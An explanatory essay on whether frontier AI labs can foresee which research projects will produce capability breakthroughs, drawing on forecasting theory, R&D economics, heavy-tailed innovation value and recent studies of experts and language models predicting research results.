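# Can an AI lab know in advance which research project will produce a breakthrough?

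## What it would mean to know in advance

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier lab may have hundreds of research projects under way at once. Most of them change little, but occasionally one gives AI systems an important new ability and the rest of the field follows. How well a lab can predict which projects will do this matters to the managers who divide up its budget and the investors who fund it.

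Labs can often forecast what will happen when they apply a known method on a larger scale, but they can much less often predict which new idea will matter. The answer also depends a lot on what counts as knowing. A manager who says "we knew this would work" may mean that the team was certain, that it thought the odds were good, or that it expected one of its twenty projects to succeed and this happened to be the one.

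### From an idea to a released model

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number. To train a model, developers run a program that repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the numbers to reduce them. Labs need computing power, called compute, to train, test and run models. People measure it in operations, chip-hours or money.

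The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then begin pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training refines the model. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Engineers then connect the model to tools such as web access, add filters for harmful content, and release it.

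Opinions differ on which stages in this sequence produce the important gains. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on evidence up to December 2025, found that recent improvements had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from letting models use more compute when answering. A breakthrough could plausibly come from any of these stages.

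Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training texts came in a different order. She trains two small models, one with the usual order and one with hers, and compares their pretraining loss, which measures how badly each predicts text it was not trained on. If her model has the lower loss, the team tries again with bigger models, since a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. These smaller experiments, which check a method before anyone uses it in a large run, are called derisking runs. The team may also fit a scaling law, a formula for how a measure such as loss changes as compute, data or model size grows.

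Eventually someone decides whether to use the new order in the final training run, which produces the version of the model that the lab releases. The full answer comes only after that run, when the lab tests the model on downstream tasks, the ones people care about, such as coding or mathematics. Even then, the lab may struggle to tell how much of the improvement came from her change, because the model also includes everyone else's changes.

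OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps in the feedback loop between having an idea and learning whether it works. Researchers must design the improvement, write tests that can detect it, build software to try it at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Forecasting whether a project will succeed therefore means forecasting the execution as well as the idea, since a bug in the test can make a sound idea appear to fail.

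People still choose which research to pursue. By August 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with limited supervision) were doing 3.1 working days of work at OpenAI for every working day of its human research staff, but very little of their output was high-level planning. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research. Several require what researchers call "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. Saying that someone has taste in this sense implies that they can foresee which ideas will work.

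Outsiders see little of the work behind a released model. The model comes at the end of a long exploration, as Denain and Wu point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), and that exploration includes experiments at many sizes and whole models that the lab never releases. The large final run is also a test. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and adds that "we are sometimes surprised by their results".

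### What makes a breakthrough decisive

A decisive capability breakthrough is a research result that lets AI systems do something important they could not do before, and that changes what the lab and its rivals work on. A technique that cuts the cost of training by a tenth may pay for itself many times over, but it doesn't qualify because it gives the model no new ability. A striking new ability also doesn't qualify if nobody builds on it.

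Reasoning models meet both conditions. Developers train them to work through a problem in explicit steps before answering. This method brought large gains in mathematics and coding, and within about a year of January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described such systems as mainstream.

Nobody can fully apply the definition on the day of the result, because it depends partly on whether rivals later change course. The label therefore usually comes afterwards. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI saw consistent returns to scale in several projects at once: self-play (in which an AI system learns by competing against itself), robotics, and networks that model language. He singles out the language work as the most notable "in retrospect", because it led to the GPT models.

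The boundary is also fuzzy, because many modest improvements can add up to a new ability, leaving no single project to predict.

### Four things a lab might know

Whether a lab knew in advance depends on the date from which "in advance" is measured. According to Pachocki, the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in scaling up reasoning models came in mid-2023, from a project named RLSlow. That was more than a year before OpenAI released a reasoning model to the public, so in one sense the lab knew early. But the project already existed and had already produced data. Interpreting an early result is easier than choosing among untested ideas, which a lab has to do first.

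At any given date, a lab might know any of four things about a project. One is whether it will work, in the narrow sense that the method does what its inventor expects at the scale the lab cares about.

A lab might know in advance how large the gain will be. But it can predict the loss of its next model without knowing what the model will be able to do, which matters more. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said of OpenAI's published loss figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. That claim is sweeping and hard to check, but there is a real gap between predicting loss and predicting capabilities. Mowshowitz adds that loss covers only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture.

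Knowing in advance might mean knowing when the result will come. An idea can be right but too early, and a company that has to pay for its compute this year gets little help from knowing that the idea will work eventually. Pachocki observes that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go together with access to compute. If so, the date of a breakthrough may depend on chips that the lab does not yet have.

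The lab might also know whether the result will matter outside the lab. That depends on customers and on rivals, who can copy the result. Denain and Wu list some of the ways rivals do this: following publications and rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, working backwards from its behaviour, or learning that something is possible and concentrating on it. A result can spread so fast that it changes the whole field and leaves the lab that paid for it with only a brief lead.

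A project can easily achieve some of these four without the others, and the chances multiply. Say a team gives its method a 50% chance of working, a 20% chance of a large gain if it works, and a 50% chance of changing what rivals do if the gain is large. The chance of a decisive breakthrough is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. A researcher who says the method will probably work and a manager who says it will almost certainly not be a breakthrough may therefore agree completely.

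### Odds, and which project

Calibration is a fairer standard than certainty, which is too much to ask of anyone doing research. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the projects she gives a 10% chance succeed, and likewise for her other percentages. A single success or failure doesn't show whether she is well calibrated, so she has to be judged on her results across many projects.

When breakthroughs are rare, it takes many projects to test an estimate of their chances. Suppose one manager thinks each of 50 unrelated projects has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, and another thinks each has a 3% chance. The lab would see no breakthroughs about 61% of the time if the first manager is right, and about 22% of the time if the second is. A threefold difference in the chance of a breakthrough matters a lot to a research budget, but the lab could finish all 50 projects without learning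 which manager was right.

A lab also needs more than calibrated forecasts to choose between projects. Suppose that 10 of 100 projects succeed. A manager who gives each project a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help the lab choose. A second manager gives 20 projects a 40% chance each and the other 80 a 2.5% chance each. Eight of the 20 succeed, and so do two of the 80. She is equally well calibrated, and a lab that followed her forecasts could drop four-fifths of its projects and keep eight of the ten successes. Her foresight is valuable even though 12 of the 20 projects she favoured fail.

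Knowing that some project will succeed is different from knowing which one will. The difference matters because labs and investors back a portfolio of projects at the same time. OpenAI has ranked about 300 projects against one another. If 300 projects each had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be about 95%, but nobody would know which project to expect it from. If instead all 300 relied on one shared assumption, and succeeded or failed together, the probability of any success would be 1%. Real portfolios presumably lie somewhere in between.

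Pachocki is confident in this collective sense. He argues that, over several years, AI keeps becoming more intelligent as labs scale it to larger computers, and he sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. If he is right, a lab can be sure of the direction without knowing which project will produce a breakthrough. It can also act on that knowledge, as OpenAI did after 2017 when it organised its research around a few directions that could use much more compute. But someone still has to make each discovery, and knowing that it was inevitable is little help to a company that makes it a year after a rival.

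### Why success stories mislead

People mostly talk about how predictable a breakthrough was after it has happened. Their judgment is then subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a result more predictable once it is known. For example, when a couple divorces, friends recall that they saw it coming, even some who had expected the marriage to last. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called this the "knew-it-all-along" effect.

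*Postdiction* (2014), a review that covers the bias, describes the effect as robust and hard to correct. For example, after President Nixon's visit to China, people overestimated how well they had predicted at the time that the two countries would renew relations. Repetition seems to make the bias worse. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* (2024), a paper on the discussions that follow training simulations, warns that instructors who have run the same case many times find it harder to recall how it first looked to them. The founders of a successful lab, who have repeatedly told the story of their big result, probably have a similar difficulty.

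Selection bias is the distortion that comes from studying only some cases, such as the projects that succeeded. Many owners of restaurants that have lasted twenty years will say their secret was to cook what they loved and ignore the doubters. Plenty of owners whose restaurants closed within a year did the same, but they are no longer there to ask. In AI research, the missing cases are abandoned projects and unreleased models. Even if every famous result had a champion who believed in it early, that is little evidence that early belief predicts success unless someone also counts the champions whose projects failed.

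### What each kind of evidence can show

A fair test needs forecasts recorded before the results, to avoid hindsight bias, and a list of projects that includes the failures, to avoid selection bias. Outsiders rarely get either from a frontier lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how companies develop the most advanced models, partly because companies are protecting trade secrets. So the evidence comes in several kinds, each covering a different part of the question.

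Tests of prediction provide the most direct evidence. Researchers describe two ideas to experts or AI models, hide the results, and count how often the forecasters pick the better one. This measures the ability to choose between ideas, though usually modest ones that someone thought worth finishing. Comparisons between small and large experiments measure how well a lab can forecast the results of a method it already has. Theory can explain why some results should be hard to predict, however skilled the forecaster, but data is needed to find out how often labs encounter them.

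Spending records show how much labs pay for exploration. A lab that knew which ideas would work could skip much of it, so heavy spending on experiments is a sign of doubt, though an indirect one because some of the money goes to other things, such as generating training data. Case histories and research managers' accounts give more direct evidence of what people expected and how they argued about it. They are also the most vulnerable to both biases and to managers' wish to appear farsighted, so documents from the time are much better evidence than memories.

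Financing deals are useful evidence because investors commit money before they know the outcome. But the price depends on both the chance of success and the size of the prize. A 5% chance of $100 billion and a 50% chance of $10 billion are both worth $5 billion on average, and it is impossible to tell from the price alone which of the two an investor had in mind. Companies have opposite incentives when they write filings and public statements. A company selling shares has legal reasons to spell out what might go wrong, but when it announces a research programme, it has strong reasons to sound confident. Comparing the two gives a fair idea of what a lab will commit itself to in public, but a much weaker idea of what its researchers privately expect.

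## Why research results are hard to foresee, in theory

One extreme view is that a lab can know nothing in advance about what it will discover, because anyone who could predict a discovery would already have made it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued something close to this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957).

Popper argued against the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that history follows laws that people can use to predict its future. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out his reasoning. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and people cannot predict by rational methods what they will come to know, because a full prediction of a discovery would already contain the discovery. Therefore they cannot predict the course of history. Thomas Malthus, for example, wrongly predicted mass starvation because he could not know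 what later generations would learn about growing food. The same reasoning seems to apply to a lab, since a manager who could describe a future breakthrough in enough detail to build it would already have the breakthrough.

But people can give odds on a discovery without knowing its content. A mathematician can reasonably give a 70% chance that someone will prove a conjecture within five years, even though she has no proof herself. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. Its own objection is that Popper's key step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things nobody knows yet, then of course nobody knows them, but it doesn't follow that there will be many such things. Popper himself allowed for limited predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what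 will happen under certain conditions.

So Popper's argument doesn't rule out the kind of forecast a lab needs, but it does draw attention to two difficulties. First, a lab can give odds only to ideas that someone has already had, so ranking them won't find a breakthrough that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Second, a more confident forecast takes more work. A manager can guess with little work that a new training method has a one-in-five chance of working. To be 95% sure, she probably has to try it, and by then the lab has done much of the research whose result she wanted to forecast.

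### Steps that don't look like the goal

A lab that knows exactly what it wants may still fail to recognise the steps that lead there. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Stanley and Lehman (2015) accept that setting an objective works well for modest aims, such as raising a factory's efficiency by 5%. They doubt that it works for ambitious goals, where the useful intermediate steps may look like no progress. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares the problem to a Chinese finger trap, which you can't escape by pulling your fingers apart until you have first pushed them together.

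The idea grew out of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a visitor some computer-generated images, she picked the ones she liked, and the program produced variations on them. Visitors could also start from a picture that somebody else had published. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes finding a picture of a car while he was breeding alien faces, when the alien's eyes moved down and turned into wheels. He would never have chosen the alien if he had been looking for a car. Most of the site's best images had a similar history. When Stanley's group had a program aim directly at such images, rewarding it for getting closer to the target, the typical results were still terrible after 30,000 generations.

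Lehman and Stanley tested the idea more carefully with simulated robots in mazes. The computer started with simple neural networks that steered the robots, then repeatedly kept the highest-scoring networks and made altered copies of them. In one version, a robot scored well if it finished close to the goal. In the other, which they call novelty search, it scored well if it finished somewhere earlier robots had not, and got no credit for being near the goal. The hardest maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40, which was no better than selecting robots at random (4 of 40).

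That striking result depended on the maze's outer walls, which limited how many new places the robots could reach. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of those walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, and the difference was not statistically significant. AI research has no such limit, so a lab can always find something new and useless to try.

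Later work in the same field reintroduced goals. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Miikkulainen, 2017) notes that novelty search can lose focus when there are many possible behaviours, and that a measure of quality can help it find useful intermediate steps. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), novelty search supplied candidate robots and people picked the intermediate ones that looked promising. The combination beat novelty search alone by a factor of three to four. Mazes are a very simple stand-in for research, but this is some evidence that human judgment about half-finished work is useful.

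Stanley and Lehman use Elvis Presley, whose signature sound came from playing around in the studio, as an example of discovery without an objective. Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, replies that Elvis and his band did have a very general objective, which was to record a good song. This seems right, and it matters for labs because "make models better at reasoning" is also a general objective. Researchers can use it to judge which results are worth following up, but not to work out what the winning method will look like.

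The argument still supports a narrower claim, which is that a lab shouldn't put much trust in a score of how far an early idea has moved it towards a distant goal. How much this matters depends on the idea. If a new ordering of the training data helps, the lab will see it in the loss fairly quickly, but an idea that becomes useful only after two other discoveries will look worthless on every measure the lab has.

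### Trying several approaches before choosing

If early judgments are unreliable, a lab can put off choosing. The economist Richard Nelson worked out when this is worthwhile, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, re-examines the example from Nelson's 1961 paper.

The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and has several possible designs. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design turns out to be good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Finishing a poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. Building a second prototype at the same time raises the chance of finding at least one good design to 64%. Since a good design saves $50 million, the extra 24 percentage points save $12 million on average, which is more than the $10 million the second prototype costs. The second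 prototype also shortens the project on average, because a good design takes 30 months less to finish.

Scherer's main objection is that Nelson left out the option of trying designs in turn. The Air Force could build one prototype, abandon it if the design is poor, and start on another. The table compares the options, and its last column adds $1 million for every month the work takes, the cost of delay that Nelson assumed.

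| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building one at a time is cheapest if delay doesn't matter, but building two at once is better once a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. The case for parallel research therefore depends heavily on the cost of being late, which is high for a company with close rivals. Scherer also finds that combining the two approaches often works best. In his calculations for projects with a 1% chance of success each, running the trials in two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, while third and fourth rounds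 added little. Researchers who learn from their failures have another reason to run projects one at a time.

Parallel work also needs a cheap test. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommends parallel work most clearly when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The test must also be informative. If flying a prototype revealed nothing about the finished aircraft, building a second one would waste $10 million.

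The atomic bomb project is the best-known case. In May 1942, US authorities were backing five methods of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, separating uranium in centrifuges was one of the two favourites. Less than a year later, the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant because they couldn't get the method to work. The other favourite, gaseous diffusion, helped produce the material for the Hiroshima bomb, in combination with a different method. If the authorities had backed only one of the two favourites in 1941, they would have had roughly an even chance of choosing the one that failed.

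### Who pays for uncertain research

Running several approaches takes money, and *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why a free market would provide too little of it. Research is risky, and investors can't fully insure against failure, because a fully insured team would have less reason to succeed. The inventor also captures only part of the benefit, because others learn from the result, hire away the staff or build on the idea. Knowledge costs almost nothing to share once it exists, so an inventor who charges for it keeps some people from using it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, which is used mainly as an input to more research.

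A large company can partly insure itself against failure by running many projects. Arrow called this an imperfect solution, and it works only if each project is small compared with the company's revenue. A lab that spends much of its budget on one training run has little of this protection.

Arrow also described a paradox in selling information. The buyer can't tell what the information is worth until she has it, and by then she has no need to pay for it. An investor deciding whether to fund a secret research idea has much the same problem. A manager has it too, to a lesser degree, when a specialist describes work she can't fully follow. Arrow suggested that a buyer in this position might estimate the information's value from the average value of similar information in the past.

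Arrow's argument has an obvious weakness today as a prediction about the total amount of research, because investors have put enormous sums into AI. He left out competition to be first. A company that expects a large prize for being first may spend heavily even though others will eventually copy its work, and several companies may pay for the same discovery. Scherer notes that this competition may bring private spending closer to what would be best for society. Competition can also affect which projects get funded. In the economic model in *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), stronger competition leads firms to develop a wider variety of projects, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Arrow's point that buyers of research can't judge what they are buying holds up better, because more money doesn't remove that problem.

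Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, warned about choosing aircraft from proposals in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps typically had companies build prototypes at their own expense and then flew them against each other. Later the Air Force chose between drawings and estimates instead. The companies were optimistic about how well their aircraft would perform and how soon they would be ready, and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. Anyone who ranks research proposals by their promised results runs the same risk of putting some of the most exaggerated ideas at the top of the list, alongside some of the best.

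### A few projects produce most of the value

Forecasting errors matter more because successful projects vary widely in value. The value of inventions has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but common enough to make up much of the total. Heights don't have a heavy tail, so the tallest tenth of adults account for only a little more than a tenth of everyone's combined height. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, measured the share of total value that went to the top tenth in eight data sets.

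| What they measured | Share of value in the top tenth |
|---|---|
| 772 German patents | 88% |
| 222 patents of US origin | 81–85% |
| Royalties on patents licensed by Harvard | 84% |
| Royalties on patents licensed by six US universities | 91.5–93% |
| Two samples of start-ups with venture capital | 59% and 62% |
| 110 high-technology companies after they sold shares to the public | 62% |
| New drugs from the 1970s and from the early 1980s | 55% and 48% |

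The two samples in the first rows came from German patents that inventors applied for in 1977 and paid to keep in force until 1995. Owners had already let the least valuable patents lapse, so the figures describe inequality among the more valuable ones. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* gives estimates from 1986 that the least valuable half of patents in France, Britain and Germany held only about 2% to 7% of the value.

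Heavy tails make averages a poor guide because a single case can change the average so much. Scherer and colleagues calculated that $1,000 set aside in 1983 for each of the 110 companies would have grown to $534,580 by the end of 1995, slightly more than the same money in the NASDAQ stock index. But three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) accounted for $207,675 of that. The other 107 together did about a third worse than the index. The researchers then found that their initial search had missed Microsoft, which belonged in the sample and would have turned $1,000 into $129,958. Adding Microsoft raises the average value per company by 23%.

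In a Pareto distribution, the number of inventions worth at least V is proportional to V^(−a), so a smaller a means that a larger share of inventions are extremely valuable. If a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of a sample never settles down as more cases are added, because sooner or later an even bigger winner pulls it up. For the most valuable cases in each data set, Scherer and colleagues estimated values of a below 1 everywhere except in drugs. They also found that a log-normal distribution usually fitted the full data better. It has a finite average, but a sample may have to be very large to estimate it well. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that a lot of variation remains even in a large portfolio.

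Success rates can mislead in a similar way. Scherer and colleagues cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, who studied research projects at 16 large companies. On average, 57% of projects met their technical goals, the companies brought 65% of those to market, and 74% of the marketed projects earned an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27%. This rate counts modest and enormous successes equally, so a manager could forecast most of the outcomes correctly and still miss the project worth more than all the others.

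All of this evidence is about money, and none of it comes from AI labs. IESE (2026), a business school, reports that the most technologically extreme breakthroughs do not bring the largest economic gains. It still seems likely that the value of AI research projects has a heavy tail, given how few methods have changed the whole field, but the exact percentages can't be assumed to apply to AI research.

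### Ten projects and a shared assumption

A lab can be fairly confident of getting a breakthrough without knowing which project will produce it. Suppose it runs ten projects, each with a 10% chance of a breakthrough, and the results are independent. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. Even if the manager learned that at least one project would succeed, the chance for any particular project would rise only from 10% to about 15%.

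Now suppose all ten projects rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false. If it is false, they all fail. If it is true, each has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, and the lab gets two successes on average. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, and the average number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%. A manager who looks at the projects one by one will see no difference between this portfolio and the first.

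Adding more projects of the same kind barely helps, because the chance of any success can never rise above 50%. Basing projects on different assumptions helps much more. Suppose a rival assumption is true exactly when the first one is false, and the lab bases five projects on each. Whichever assumption is true, five projects each have a 20% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. That is slightly higher than with ten independent projects, even though the lab knows in advance that half of its projects must fail. If a small test can show which assumption is true before the lab starts, the lab can do better still by basing all ten projects on the true assumption.

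In practice, it is hard to know how many assumptions a set of projects shares. Scherer warns that the results of parallel projects may not be independent when a single organisation runs them all and favours certain broad technical approaches. Projects may also share an assumption because of how the lab tests its ideas. If ten teams work on different methods but all test them on small models, they all assume that the results will carry over to large ones.

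## Tests of whether experts and AI models can pick the better idea

Since 2025, several research groups have directly tested how well people and AI models can predict the results of AI research, usually by asking them to pick the better of two ideas before seeing how either turned out. Guessing is right half the time on average, so their skill is measured by how far above 50% they score.

### Specialists judging their own field

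In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from papers at leading AI conferences. A pair might be two methods of "jailbreaking" a model, or getting it to ignore its safety rules. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, because differences between papers' results often come from how people ran the experiments. Students experienced in reading AI papers checked the pairs against the original papers, which left 1,585 pairs for testing.

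To test people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 of these pairs, on five topics in language model research, and recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic. The researchers had written an average of 18.6 papers, and about two-thirds had published on the topic they judged. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and had to give a reason for their choice. A majority of the five picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

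Each expert sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but that figure overstates how much they agreed, because each expert's own vote counted toward the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would each side with the majority about 69% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also report a higher figure, 60%, which counts only the best of the five researchers on each topic. But they picked the best researcher using the same answers they were scoring. Each topic had nine pairs on average, and the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs would score about 69%. The expected score is somewhat lower for people who tend to agree, as these researchers did, but the 60% is still no evidence that a few of them had foresight.

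Experts may still have some ability to pick good ideas, despite this result. With only 45 pairs, a panel that is right 60% of the time on average would score this low in about one test out of eleven. These pairs also seem to have been harder than most, since an AI system that got 77% of all 1,585 pairs right got only 64.4% of these right. The experts spent nine minutes with a written summary, while a research manager can question the team and ask for early data. The test also leaves out the many bad ideas that nobody would have developed far enough to publish. Those may be easy to reject, and a lab's managers presumably do so every week.

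Still, these specialists were choosing between finished, publishable methods in their own field, and their combined judgment was no more accurate than chance.

### What AI models can learn from past results

The system that beat them was built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 6,000 pairs of older ideas with their results, and gave it a program that searched for related papers and summarised them. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and the search covered only papers from before that date, so the system couldn't look up the answer.

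The system got seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did. Two equally good forecasters whose mistakes were unrelated would differ by that much about one time in six, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the system is better. The 77% result on the full set is far more reliable because that set is much larger.

Models often favour whichever idea they see first, so Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. Under this rule, guessing at random each time would score only 25%. Models without the extra training scored around 50%, so they were probably somewhat better than random guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better.

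Almost all the improvement came from fine-tuning on the examples, which raised GPT-4.1 from about 51% to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%. GPT-4.1 reached only 48% when it was trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The system learned something useful from past results, but nobody can say exactly what, so it can't help a manager who wants to know why it picked one project over another.

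The system may have learned shortcuts, such as preferring complicated ideas. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous labs to the descriptions of losing ideas, but this didn't mislead it. They then tested 289 other shortcuts proposed by an AI model. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a shortcut favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it favoured the losing one. The system does seem to prefer some kinds of ideas, such as those specialised to a particular task, but these preferences explain only part of its success.

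Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, show that a much smaller model can learn a similar skill. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark, and kept 869 for testing. They trained models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The better one, Qwen3-8B, scored about 25% before training, which is what guessing gives under the strict rule, and 77.1% after. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, scored 61.1%.

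The small model was more accurate when the two methods' scores were further apart. It was right about 71% of the time when the scores differed by roughly one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread on that leaderboard), and about 85% of the time when they differed by two or three.

But the main test involved little real forecasting. Mule and colleagues kept the test ideas separate from the training ideas, though both came from the same years. Training a model on which kinds of method did well in a given year gives it an advantage in judging other methods from that year, which a lab choosing its next project doesn't have.

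Mule and colleagues ran two harder tests. One used 705 pairs from leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later. The best version of the small model got 49% of these right and GPT-5 got 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing but far below 77%. The other test used pairs from Wen and colleagues, on which the best version scored 67.5%.

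Some versions of the small model also had to explain their choices, and the explanations were often poor. One learned to give superficial reasons, for example that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Another stopped explaining and gave only its answer.

The cleanest test of forecasting used unpublished projects. Wen and colleagues obtained the results of 35 ideas for prompting language models (wording the instructions to get better answers). About half of the ideas came from people and the rest from an AI model, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. After ties were dropped, 33 pairs remained, each matching a new idea against the standard method it was meant to beat. The forecasting system picked the better of the two in 21 pairs, or 63.6%.

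Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A forecaster could also beat 50% by always picking the same side, if new ideas usually won or usually lost. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for deciding how to spend a research budget. For now, a reasonable estimate is that a specially trained model can pick the better of two new ideas of this kind about 64% of the time. The higher figures come from easier tests.

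### Ratings before and after the work

The unpublished ideas came from a project that also shows how first impressions can mislead. In an earlier study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 researchers write and rate ideas. The raters, who weren't told which ideas came from an AI model, judged the AI's ideas to be more novel than the experts'. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it, and other experts rated the result.

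Ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI's early lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. A funder who relied on the first ratings would have leaned towards the AI's ideas without getting better projects.

This was a small study of one kind of research, and the final ratings were still opinions. But the result has a plausible explanation. A proposal can sound original and well argued even if nothing in it would work, and language models are very good at writing proposals like that. The US Air Force had the same trouble with optimistic proposals for aircraft.

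People also disagree a lot about proposals that nobody has carried out. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an AI model wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

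Before discussing two proposals, researchers agreed about which was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. The most common reason, at 23%, was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

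To build a usable test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and whose scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time, but that estimate combines scores from people who may each have seen only one of the two proposals. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures cover only pairs on which a researcher had a clear preference, so they are weak evidence about close calls.

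The best of the 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, and the others all scored within the range explainable by chance. But if 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would also score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Models did worse when both proposals answered the same question, partly because they gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, a factor the researchers had been told to ignore.

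General ability doesn't seem to help much on this test. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance. But each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to random error.

TASTE measures agreement with experts and has no experimental results to check the experts against. If the ten researchers all had too much faith in some technique, a model that shared their mistake would score higher than one that didn't. The experts' performance in the test by Wen and colleagues makes this plausible. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. Both might have judged better with more time and information.

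### Choosing the question

So far, the forecasters have mostly chosen between ways of reaching a given goal. A lab also has to decide which goals to pursue. For example, reasoning models became important partly because someone thought it was worth training a model to reason at length before it was clear how to do it well.

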